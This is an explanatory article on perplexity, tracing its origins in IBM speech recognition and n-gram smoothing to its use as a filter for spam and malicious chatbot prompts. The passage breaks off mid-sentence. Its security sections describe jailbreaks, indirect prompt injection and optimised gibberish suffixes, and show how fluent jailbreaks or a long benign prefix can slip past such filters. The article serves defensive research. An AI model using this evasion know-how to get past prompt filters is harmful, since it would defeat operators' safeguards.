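# Perplexity as a detector of malicious prompts, from IBM speech recognition to language model security

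## What perplexity measures and what a perplexity filter does

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The lower the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came, the higher the perplexity. Speech recognition engineers at IBM coined the term in the 1970s, and for most of its history researchers used perplexity to compare language models. From 2023, security researchers also used it to detect attacks on chatbots. Some attacks contain strings of characters that hardly resemble human writing, and language models predict such strings very badly, so a program called a perplexity filter can score each incoming prompt and flag those whose perplexity is too high.

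### Language models, tokens and surprisal

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the tokens before it. A token is the unit of text the model reads, and can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens. It can break an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces, down to single letters if necessary, so that no word falls outside the model's vocabulary. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a speech recogniser choosing between two phrases that sound alike, "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish". A language model gives the first a higher probability.

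Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on everything before it, yields the probability of the whole text:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Such products quickly become tiny, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

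surprisal(wᵢ) = −log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One bit is about 0.693 nats. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and perplexity

Entropy is the surprisal that a source of symbols produces on average, reckoned with the source's true probabilities p:

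H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the remaining four, 1/64 each. The entropy is 2 bits. If all eight had the same chance, it would be 3 bits, because the outcome would be harder to predict. Entropy is a property of the source, here the probabilities of each horse winning, so the result of a single race has a surprisal but no entropy.

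Nobody has the true probabilities of English. What people have is a model, m, and the average surprisal that the model assigns to what the source produces is the cross-entropy:

H(p, m) = −Σ p(x) log₂ m(x)

Cross-entropy can never be lower than the entropy. Someone who treats the eight horses as equally likely to win, when they are not, uses 3 bits per race instead of an average of 2, and the extra bit comes from using the wrong model.

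For an actual text of n tokens, the average over the source gives way to an average over the tokens:

cross-entropy of the text = −(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A theorem of information theory justifies the step for very long sequences from a source whose statistics do not change over time. Language does not meet that condition, and a chatbot prompt is not very long. It is therefore safest to read the number for a prompt as the model's average surprisal on that text, not as an estimate of a property of the language itself.

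Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits) = e^(average surprisal in nats) = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

The base makes no difference as long as the logarithm and the exponential share it. Suppose a text has four tokens, with these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal in bits | Surprisal in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Second | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
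| Third | 1/8 | 3 | 2.08 |
| Fourth | 1/16 | 4 | 2.77 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 1.73 |

The perplexity is 2^2.5, or e^1.73, which is about 5.7. It can also be calculated as the fourth root of 1024, because the four probabilities multiply to 1/1024. A model that chose among 5.7 equally likely tokens at every step would have the same average surprisal.

Reading perplexity as a number of choices is helpful but has a limit, as another example from Jurafsky and Martin shows. Take a language with only three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", but about 6.6 on "blue blue blue blue red", more than twice the number of words in the language. Perplexity rises without limit as a model gives lower probability to the words that appear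 in the text, and a perplexity filter relies on this.

### What the number depends on

A text's perplexity depends on the scoring model, the language model that supplies the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them all on the same separate set of 1.5 million words from that newspaper. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109.

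Modern models also differ from one another, though less dramatically. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written text by its perplexity, repeated its experiments with GPT-2 as the scoring model instead of GPT-Neo, which was trained on a larger and more varied dataset. The false alarm rate rose by 0.061, or about six more texts in every hundred, and performance fell most on languages other than English. Psycholinguists, who use surprisal to predict how long people take to read a word, face the same problem, and *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) criticises the habit of computing surprisal from dozens or hundreds of language models as if they were interchangeable.

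The tokeniser also affects perplexity, because perplexity is an average per token. In the example above, a text with a probability of 1/1024 had four tokens and a perplexity of 5.7. If another tokeniser split the same text into five tokens and the model gave the text the same probability, the perplexity would be 4. Vocabulary size matters too. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider untrained models, which spread their probability about evenly over all the tokens in the vocabulary. The surprisal per token is then the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so the perplexity equals the vocabulary size. An untrained model with 200,000 tokens therefore has four times the perplexity of one with 50,000, although neither has learned anything. The distortion is smaller for trained models. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, which compares 19 models on one standard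 text collection, puts the effect of tokenisation at up to 21.6%.

A common remedy is to divide the total surprisal by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokeniser. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends this measure, bits per byte, as independent of tokenisation. Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute this because, among their untrained models, those with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens still scored best in bits per byte on English web text. The dispute matters a good deal to people who rank models, but someone who runs a filter can avoid it by choosing one scoring model, setting the threshold on that model's scores, and setting a new one whenever the model changes.

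Perplexity also depends on the preceding context. The opening tokens of a text often have high surprisal because the model has little context from which to predict them. *Ask a Local* (2025), which compares perplexities across models to find false statements, leaves out up to five of these tokens when it puts the models on a common scale. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026), which looks for intrusions in computer logs, deliberately adds context by placing earlier log entries before the one under test and computing the new entry's perplexity given the old ones. Similarly, a prompt scored after a chatbot's standing instructions will get a slightly different perplexity than the same prompt scored alone, so a threshold that suits one arrangement may not suit the other.

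Perplexity does not reliably depend on whether a text is meant to do harm. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 136.60 for "This film is good", 237.38 for "This film is bad" and 1044.97 for "This film is goodd". Reversing the meaning of the first sentence less than doubles its perplexity, while a typing error that leaves the meaning unchanged multiplies it by more than seven.

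### The kinds of malicious prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give output that its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from that task. The person using the model may be innocent, and the attacker may never talk to the model. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, traces the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. NIST also uses the term "prompt injection" when users type the overriding instructions themselves, and calls the email or web page case "indirect" prompt injection.

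Whether a perplexity filter catches an attack depends more on the attack's wording than on its purpose. An optimised suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to a request to make the model comply. The search keeps whichever tokens bring the model closer to compliance. Unless the attacker adds a further condition, the search doesn't reward grammar or sense, so the result is usually gibberish. A fluent jailbreak has the same purpose but uses readable language, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story or role-play. Injected instructions can also be either gibberish or readable prose.

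Short requests with an optimised suffix have much higher perplexity than ordinary prompts. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, the write-up of a course project, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of several collections of prompts. Harmless prompts from a reading-comprehension dataset mostly scored between 10 and 90, and jailbreaks written by people mostly scored between 20 and 60. Short requests with an optimised suffix scored above 1,000. Almost any sensible threshold would catch these requests, but no threshold could separate the human-written jailbreaks from the harmless prompts.

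### The filter as a rule

A perplexity filter computes the perplexity of a prompt and flags the prompt if the perplexity is greater than a threshold T. The operator can then refuse the flagged prompt or pass it to a slower, more careful check.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold T at the highest perplexity found in a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so that none of these requests would trigger the filter. They intended the filter to catch the strings that attackers add to a request, and relied on the model's own training to make it refuse plainly worded harmful requests.

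Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish in a long stretch of normal text. Suppose a request of 15 tokens with a perplexity of 10 is followed by a suffix of 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* used similar figures in a simulation. Averaging the surprisals gives the whole prompt a perplexity of about 1,600. If the request has 300 tokens instead of 15, the figure drops to about 20, which is unremarkable. (The calculation assumes that the request does not change the probabilities of the suffix, which is only roughly true.) A windowed filter avoids this problem by scoring short stretches separately and flagging the prompt if any of them exceeds the threshold. Jain and colleagues used stretches of 10 tokens. Perplexity varies more across short stretches than across whole texts, so a windowed filter needs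 its own threshold.

Thresholds in different papers can apply to different quantities, so their values are not always directly comparable. Jain and colleagues compare their threshold T with the average surprisal, which is the logarithm of the perplexity, although they also call T a "maximum perplexity". *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* sets its threshold at a perplexity of 1,000, which is 6.9 nats or 10.0 bits on the logarithmic scale. A filter that used 6.9 as a perplexity threshold would flag nearly every prompt, and it would flag none if it compared the logarithm with 1,000.

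A perplexity filter can score prompts with the model it protects or with a different one. According to *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, researchers who design attacks typically score their prompts with the target model, while those who design defences more often use a single separate model. A prompt described as "low-perplexity" in an attack paper may therefore score quite differently under a defender's filter. The protected model computes token probabilities anyway, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's Gemini models, suggests that a well-built filter using those probabilities might add no computation.

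### Counting the errors

A filter can go wrong by flagging a harmless prompt or by letting a malicious one through. Three ratios describe how often it does so:

- False positive rate: of all harmless prompts, the share that the filter flags.
- Recall: of all malicious prompts, the share that the filter flags.
- Precision: of all flagged prompts, the share that really are malicious.

Some papers give pass rates instead. The pass rate of malicious prompts is one minus the recall, and the pass rate of harmless prompts is one minus the false positive rate. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and usually the recall, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

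Precision depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the filter itself. On a test set of 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless prompts, a filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 4,500 malicious prompts and 250 harmless ones, so its precision is about 95%. If only 100 of 10,000 prompts are malicious, the same filter flags 90 malicious prompts and 495 harmless ones. Its precision falls to about 15%, and most of the people whose prompts it flags are ordinary users.

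## Speech recognition at IBM, 1972–1992: the coining of perplexity and the interpolated model

### Shannon and the predictability of English

The engineers who coined the term perplexity took its mathematics from information theory, which Claude Shannon had founded a generation earlier. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) studied how to reproduce a message sent over a channel that may add noise. More predictable messages take fewer bits to send, so engineers had a practical reason to ask how predictable English is.

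Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) begins with tables of letter frequencies. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. Allowing for how often each letter occurs lowers the figure to 4.14 bits. Knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.3. Each step uses what is now called an n-gram model, which uses counts to predict each symbol from the n−1 before it.

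Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, so he drew on how much people implicitly know about the statistics of English. His subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and learned the right answer after each miss. In one passage the subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, and most of the misses came at the beginnings of words and syllables. In a second version the subject kept guessing until the answer was right. Of 102 characters, 79 took a single guess and eight took more than five.

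To get from guesses to bits, Shannon replaced each character with the number of guesses it took. Somebody who would always guess exactly as the subject did could recover the passage from these numbers, so the numbers contain the same information as the text. They are also much easier to analyse, because most of them are 1. If qᵢ is the share of characters that took i guesses, the entropy per character lies between two bounds:

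Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The main experiment used samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew the preceding 100 characters, the first guess at the next one was right 80 times in 100, and the bounds on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. These correspond to perplexities of about 1.5 and 2.5, so a good reader with that much context is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely characters, out of 27 possible ones (the letters and the space). Shannon warned of considerable sampling error, and his proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal predictor, which a human subject is not. He was still fairly confident of both bounds.

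### Two models in one recogniser

IBM set up a group for continuous speech recognition in early 1972. Frederick Jelinek, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), traces the decision to a worry that computers would one day be powerful enough for everybody, leaving IBM with nothing more to sell, and to a suggestion that speech recognition would need a great deal of computing. Jelinek came from Cornell University for a summer job and was running the group by the end of the summer.

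He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in information theory, and they treated speech as a noisy channel. The speaker's words go in at one end, sound comes out at the other, and the recogniser has to work back from the sound to the words. Write A for the sound, which IBM's system turned into a string of symbols, one per hundredth of a second, from an alphabet of 200. Write W for a candidate string of words. The recogniser looks for the W with the highest probability given A. By Bayes' rule,

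P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and choose the W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that someone who meant to say W would produce the sound A. The second, the language model, is the probability that someone would say W. Both names come from IBM. Suppose "I will be bassoon dish" matches a recording twice as well as "I will be back soonish" under the acoustic model, but the language model gives the second phrase a probability a thousand times higher. The product then favours "back soonish" by 500 to 1.

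For its first task, the group invented a small artificial language called the New Raleigh grammar, which is a network of states. A program starts at the first state, picks an outgoing path at random, picks a random word from the list attached to that path, and repeats this until it reaches the final state. The sentences it produces are grammatical but mostly absurd, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Native speakers of American English read them aloud in a soundproof room.

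Because the group had built the grammar, it knew the exact probability of every sentence. The language model was therefore perfect, and the group could use the grammar's entropy as a rough measure of how hard the recognition task was.

### Why the group rejected the branching factor

From 1971 the US defence research agency ARPA funded a rival project, whose participants also tested their systems on artificial grammars. They measured a grammar's difficulty by its branching factor, the average number of words it allows next. This is already a better measure than vocabulary size. *Branching factor (perplexity factor)*, a handbook page on speech systems, gives the example of a menu-driven system with a lexicon of 100 words that has just asked a yes-or-no question. The system only has to tell two words apart, however large its lexicon is.

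Jelinek nevertheless called the branching factor a "false measure". One problem is that it ignores probability. If a grammar allows two words at some point, and speakers choose one of them 99% of the time, the branching factor is 2 but the perplexity is only 1.06.

It is also an arithmetic mean, so a few positions with many choices can dominate it. Suppose a grammar generates ten-word sentences, with two choices in nine of the positions and 1,000 in the tenth, all equally likely. The average number of choices is 101.8, but the grammar generates 2⁹ × 1,000 = 512,000 sentences, the same number as a grammar with about 3.7 choices in each position. Perplexity is a geometric mean, so its value here is about 3.7.

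Jelinek, with Bahl, Robert Mercer and a colleague named Baker, made the case against the branching factor in 1977, in an abstract for a meeting of the Acoustical Society of America. Its title was *Perplexity—a measure of the difficulty of speech recognition tasks*. The abstract rejects vocabulary size and both a "static" and a "dynamic" version of the branching factor, and it gives figures for three tasks:

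| Task | Vocabulary | Dynamic branching factor | Perplexity per word | Perplexity per phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 | 2.14 |
| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 | 1.69 |
| CMU-AIX05 | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 | 1.52 |

A phone is a single speech sound. CMU-AIX05 is a task from Carnegie Mellon University, which took part in the ARPA project. It looks almost five times as hard as IBM-Raleigh by branching factor and four times as hard by vocabulary, but slightly easier by perplexity. IBM-Lasers has a branching factor equal to its vocabulary size, which suggests that its grammar ruled out no word at any point. Its perplexity is only about 21 because some words were far more likely than others.

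Some finite-state grammars specify which sentences are permitted but not how probable they are, and entropy can't be calculated without probabilities. According to the abstract, for any such grammar some assignment of probabilities maximizes the entropy. The perplexity calculated from that assignment is a worst case, because it describes the least predictable language the grammar permits.

According to the abstract, perplexity has weaknesses too. One, which Jelinek later named, is that it ignores how alike the words sound. A recogniser can tell "yes" from "no" more easily than "B" from "D", but both choices have a perplexity of 2 if the words are equally likely.

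The perplexities Jelinek recalled in 2009 are less reliable than the 1977 table. He put the New Raleigh grammar at about 7, which is close to the table's figure, and the ARPA project's "Resource Management" grammar at 2, which matches nothing in the table. His figures only make sense if entropy is measured per word, but the formula he printed raises 2 to the entropy of a whole sentence, which would give an enormous number for any grammar with many sentences.

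Perplexity began as a property of a recognition task. The group calculated it from an artificial grammar with known probabilities, without a test text or a model whose predictions might be wrong. The group started using both when it gave up artificial grammars.

### Counting trigrams

Around 1978 the group moved on to natural language, using sentences from IBM's internal correspondence read aloud with a pause after each word. The system had a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The group named it Tangora after Albert Tangora, who typed 147 words a minute for an hour at a New York business show in 1923.

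Nobody had designed the language of IBM's letters, so nobody knew the probability of a sentence in it. A linguist in the group, Stan Petrick, had once promised to "just make a little grammar", but he never did. At the suggestion of the computer scientist John Cocke, the group used trigrams, which are sequences of three words. A trigram model assumes that the probability of a word depends only on the two words before it, and the obvious way to estimate that probability is to count:

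f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = C(w₁, w₂, w₃) / C(w₁, w₂)

Here C is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text, and f is a relative frequency.

The group therefore had to calculate perplexity from the probability its model assigned to a sample of real text. A high perplexity might now mean that the task was hard, the model was poor, or the sample was unlike the training text.

Raw counts make a very bad model by this test. A vocabulary of 5,000 words has 125 billion possible trigrams, and no training text of the time could have contained more than a tiny fraction of them. Every trigram missing from the text has a relative frequency of zero. *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1998) shows the effect with a bigram model, which looks at only one previous word, trained on three sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and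 "She read a book by Cher".

For the new sentence "John read a book", the model multiplies five frequencies, the last being the chance that a sentence ends after "book":

1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/18, or about 0.06

The perplexity over these five predictions is 1.8. The sentence "Cher read a book" is no more unusual, but "read" never follows "Cher" in the training text. One factor is therefore zero, which makes the product zero and the perplexity infinite. A speech recogniser will always get this sentence wrong, however clearly somebody pronounces it, because the acoustic probability is multiplied by zero.

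Methods that repair this are called smoothing methods, because they lower high probabilities and raise low ones. The simplest adds one to every count. In the example, "Cher read a book" then gets a probability of about 0.00003 and a perplexity of 8.0, while "John read a book" gets 0.0001 and 6.1. But this method gives the same probability to all unseen pairs that begin with the same word. If neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in the training text, the two are rated equally likely, although "the" is much more common than "thou".

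### What interpolation added

IBM's solution was to mix the trigram estimate with estimates that use less context:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

The three weights are never negative and add up to 1. The first term uses the two previous words, the second uses one, and the third is how common the word is. Jelinek and Mercer described the general method in *Interpolated estimation of Markov source parameters from sparse data* in 1980. The abstract on perplexity had appeared three years earlier, which suggests that IBM did not devise perplexity as a score for this model.

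Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a word turns up that has never followed the two words before it. Its trigram frequency is 0. It has followed the last word 2% of the time, and it makes up 0.1% of the training text. Its probability is

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061

The surprisal is 7.4 bits, whereas raw trigram counts would have made it infinite. Interpolation takes the probability it gives to unseen trigrams from those that did occur in the training text. If the trigram frequency had been 0.5 instead of 0, the interpolated probability would be 0.3061, and the surprisal would be 1.7 bits instead of the 1 bit given by raw counts.

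A word that never occurs in the training text still has a frequency of zero in all three terms. IBM's later models therefore added a fourth term, which gave every vocabulary entry the same small probability, and an "unknown" entry for words outside the vocabulary. With these additions, every text, even gibberish, has a nonzero probability and therefore a finite perplexity.

### Deleted interpolation

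Choosing the weights to fit the training text does not work. Every trigram in that text has already been counted, so the trigram frequencies alone fit it best, and the weights would come out as λ₃ = 1 and zero for the rest. The model would then use only the raw trigram counts.

The remedy is to take the counts from most of the text and estimate the weights from a smaller, held-out part, which contains unseen trigrams in roughly the proportion that new text would.

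1. Count words, bigrams and trigrams in the larger part, and calculate the frequencies f₃, f₂ and f₁ for each word of the held-out part.
2. Start with any positive weights that add up to 1.
3. For each held-out word, calculate what share of its interpolated probability each term contributed.
4. Average these shares over all the held-out words. The averages are the new weights.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until the weights stop changing.

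As a formula, with N held-out words, the new value of weight j is

λⱼ(new) = (1/N) Σ [ λⱼ fⱼ / (λ₃ f₃ + λ₂ f₂ + λ₁ f₁) ]

where the sum runs over the held-out words. This is a simple case of the forward-backward or Baum-Welch algorithm, which speech engineers also used to train acoustic models. Here is one round, with a held-out text of only two words, starting from the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

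| | Trigram | Bigram | Single word | Interpolated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word, frequencies | 0 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0061 |
| First word, shares | 0 | 0.984 | 0.016 | |
| Second word, frequencies | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.271 |
| Second word, shares | 0.886 | 0.111 | 0.004 | |
| New weights | 0.443 | 0.547 | 0.010 | |

The trigram term's weight falls because the term contributed nothing to the first word's probability. With the new weights, the two words have probabilities of 0.0110 and 0.232, and their joint perplexity falls from 24.6 to 19.8. No round can raise the perplexity of the held-out text, and the procedure ends at the weights that minimize it. Training thus aimed to lower perplexity, which was already the measure of success.

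Held-out text contributes nothing to the counts. Deleted interpolation avoids this waste by rotating which part is held out. MacKay and Peto (1995), in *Hierarchical Dirichlet language model*, describe it as a form of cross-validation. The method divides the text into blocks, predicts each "deleted" block from counts over all the others, and adjusts the weights to make these predictions as good as possible. MacKay and Peto wanted a model with a firmer basis in probability theory, and called the underlying mixture a "kludge".

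A single set of weights for all contexts is also too crude. Trigram frequencies are reliable and should get a weight near 1 when the previous two words have occurred together thousands of times, but they are nearly worthless when the pair has occurred once. Giving every pair its own weights would need an enormous amount of held-out text, so Jelinek and Mercer grouped the contexts and gave each group one set of weights. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition* (Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer, 1983) grouped contexts by how often they had occurred. Chen later got better results by grouping them according to the average count of the different words seen after them.

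The method spread beyond IBM. *A fast algorithm for deleted interpolation* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1991) lists Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, BBN's Byblos and IBM's Tangora among the systems that used it, and derives a faster way to find the weights.

### Back-off, Kneser-Ney and a fair comparison

Slava Katz, also at IBM, published an alternative in 1987. His back-off model uses the shorter context only when the longer one has a count of zero. To free some probability for the unseen cases, it first reduces the small counts, following an estimate by the statistician I. J. Good, who developed an idea of Alan Turing's. A sequence seen r times counts as if it had occurred

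r* = (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ

times, where nᵣ is the number of different sequences seen exactly r times. If 1,000 trigrams occur once and 400 occur twice, each of those seen once counts as 0.8 of an occurrence. Katz scaled these reductions so that the freed probability would match Good's estimate for unseen sequences, and left counts above five alone.

Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney improved the shorter-context estimate in 1995. The word "Francisco" may be common in a text but occur only after "San". A model that falls back on overall frequency will then predict "Francisco" after many words that it never follows. Kneser-Ney smoothing instead counts how many different words precede it. "Francisco" therefore gets a very low probability in a new context, while the count for the bigram "San Francisco" still makes it likely after "San".

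By then there were many methods and little evidence for choosing among them. Katz had tested his own on a single set of 100 sentences, where his trigram model had a perplexity of 88 and Jelinek and Mercer's had 89. Chen and Goodman compared the main methods on several collections of text, with different amounts of training data and with both bigrams and trigrams. They found that Katz's advantage held only for large training sets, and that Jelinek and Mercer's interpolation did better on small ones. A modified version of Kneser-Ney smoothing beat every other method they tested. They reported that n-gram models typically had perplexities of about 50 to almost 1,000 on English, depending on the kind of text. Neural networks later replaced n-gram models in most uses, though security researchers have since returned to n-gram models.

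### A bound on the entropy of English

In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM (1992) estimated the entropy of English, as Shannon had, but with a trigram model instead of a human subject. They used the model's cross-entropy on a long sample of English as an upper bound. Cross-entropy is never lower than the entropy of the language, and a better model gives a tighter bound.

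Their training text had 583 million tokens from 18 sources, including news agencies, encyclopedias, office mail, Sherlock Holmes stories and the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. The test text was the Brown Corpus, Brown University's collection of 500 samples of American prose from 1961. It had to stay out of the training text because otherwise, they pointed out, one could build a model that gave it a probability of 1 and claim an entropy of zero. Even restricting the model to the words that occur in the test text would have invalidated the bound.

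The model predicted tokens with an interpolated trigram component whose weights were grouped by count. Smaller components predicted spelling, capital letters and spaces, so the full model gave a probability to every printable character. Its cross-entropy was 1.75 bits per character, of which predicting the tokens accounted for 1.61. The standard Unix compression program of the day used 4.43 bits per character on the same text.

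The vocabulary had 293,181 entries but lacked "Khrushchev", which occurs 68 times in the corpus. For such words, the model generated a length and then drew each character with equal probability from the 95 printable ones. This takes about 6.6 bits per character, nearly four times the average for the corpus, not counting the bits needed to choose the unknown token. Any string of random characters would have needed at least as many bits per character.

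The bound is higher than Shannon's 0.6 to 1.3 bits, but the two are not strictly comparable because Shannon used 27 characters and a much smaller sample. Brown and colleagues thought that people probably predict English better than their model did. They wrote that, linguistically, the trigram idea "seems almost moronic", and invited others to beat their figure on the same corpus.

The result is often quoted as a perplexity of 247 per word, but that figure is not in the paper and does not fit its data. A perplexity of 247 is 7.95 bits per word, which at 1.75 bits per character implies words about 4.5 characters long. That is a fair average for the letters in an English word, but the 1.75 bits also apply to spaces and punctuation. The paper gives 5.96 million characters and 1,014,312 tokens, or 5.9 characters per token. At 1.75 bits per character, that is 10.3 bits per token, a perplexity of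 about 1,250. Counting only the 1.61 bits per character for the choice of tokens gives a perplexity of about 700.

The paper also shows how much the idea had changed since 1977. Brown and colleagues still describe word perplexity as a common measure of the difficulty of a recognition task, but they describe their own result as the logarithm of the perplexity of "a sample of text with respect to a language model", which is the form a perplexity filter uses.

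### Lower perplexity and fewer errors

Perplexity was useful to speech engineers only to the extent that it predicted recognition errors. They measured these errors by the word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken.

Within one task, a better language model could greatly reduce errors. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Language Modelling* reports Kai-Fu Lee's 1988 results on a task with a 997-word vocabulary. The error rate was 29.4% without a language model, 6.3% with a list of permitted word pairs (perplexity about 60), and 4.2% with a bigram model (perplexity about 20). Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* plots a similar series of results and shows a nearly linear relationship between the entropy of the language model and the logarithm of the odds of an error.

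Textual predictability also matters to recognisers that have no separate language model. Robertson, Penn and Dunbar (2024) found in *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition* that one such neural system made stronger use of textual context than an older design that combined several models.

Across tasks the relation is much looser, as the weakness that Jelinek named would lead one to expect. ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity* gives these rounded figures, among others:

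| Task | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken letters and digits | 36 | 36 | 8% |
| Air travel enquiries | 1,800 | 12 | 4% |
| Resource Management | 1,000 | 60 | 4% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% |
| Broadcast news | over 80,000 | 200–250 | 20% |
| Conversation | over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% |

Conversation has about half the perplexity of newspaper text but twice the error rate. Spoken letters and digits also have twice the error rate of Resource Management despite their lower perplexity, presumably because so many letters of the alphabet rhyme. The same page quotes a formula by William Fisher of NIST for predicting the error rate from perplexity. For a perplexity of 60, it gives an error rate of about 26%, but the rate in the table is 4%, so the formula does not hold for every task.

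Even on a single task, two models with the same perplexity can lead to different error rates. In earlier work, Clarkson and Robinson had combined many small models, each for a topic or style, into mixtures that had much lower perplexities than an ordinary trigram model but did not reduce errors. To study this, they trained one mixture on only 42% of the data in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures* (1999), which raised its perplexity to 134.4, the same as the trigram model's. On recordings of broadcast news, the error rate was 37.9% with the trigram model and 39.3% with the mixture.

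The two models had given almost the same spread of probabilities to the words that occurred, so the difference had to come from the words that did not occur. Perplexity does not measure how a model divides probability among those words. If the correct word has a probability of 0.1, its surprisal is the same whether the remaining 0.9 is spread thinly over thousands of words or belongs almost entirely to one. A recogniser is much more likely to make an error in the second case, especially if the competing word sounds similar.

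Clarkson and Robinson then tested 50 models of various kinds and found a correlation of 0.955 between perplexity and word error rate. Yet *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006) calls it a "well known fact" that the two are poorly correlated. The strength of the correlation depends heavily on the choice of models. A set that ranges from crude bigram models to good trigram models will usually show a strong correlation, even if perplexity is a poor guide to error rate among models with similar perplexities. Chen and Goodman, whose models differed only in their smoothing, found an especially strong relation, and their better methods reduced the error rate by up to one percentage point. Perplexity predicts error rate less reliably when models differ in design but have similar perplexities, and researchers trying to improve a good model spend most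 of their time comparing such models.

Clarkson and Robinson's own remedy combined the surprisal of the correct word with the entropy of the model's whole prediction at that point. This raised the correlation from 0.966, for the logarithm of perplexity, to 0.971. Choosing their mixture weights by the new measure instead of by perplexity lowered the error rate by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

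## From judging models to judging texts: spam, web pages and machine writing, 2005–2024

### Comparing texts under one model

A perplexity score depends on both a model and a text, so the same formula can be used to compare models or to compare texts. Speech researchers tested different models on the same text, and a lower score meant a better model. A filter uses one model to score many texts, and a lower score means that a text is more like the model's training data.

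Comparing texts is messier than comparing models on the same sample, where each model is scored on the same rare names and awkward sentences. Two texts scored by the same model may differ in perplexity for reasons unrelated to what the operator wants to find, such as short length, an obscure subject or many stock phrases.

Researchers began using perplexity to judge texts rather than models before anyone applied it to spam, because they were short of training text. A language model works best when its training text resembles what it will have to predict, and there is seldom enough such text. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, trace one remedy to Lin and colleagues in 1997 and Gao and colleagues in 2002. Both groups trained a model on the small sample of suitable text they had, used it to score pieces of a larger mixed collection, and kept the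 pieces whose perplexity fell below a threshold.

### Spam in blogs and email

By 2005 spammers were filling blogs with comments written only to carry a link, because links raised a site's rank in search engines. Unlike an email, a blog comment should resemble a known text, the post above it. In *Blocking Blog Spam with Language Model Disagreement*, Mishne, Carmel and Lempel (2005) built a small language model of the post and another of each comment, and measured how much the two models differed.

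Each model contains only word frequencies. It gives a weight of 0.9 to the frequencies in the post or comment itself and 0.1 to those of the web at large, which is the interpolation method of Jelinek and Mercer. The distance between the comment's model C and the post's model P is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

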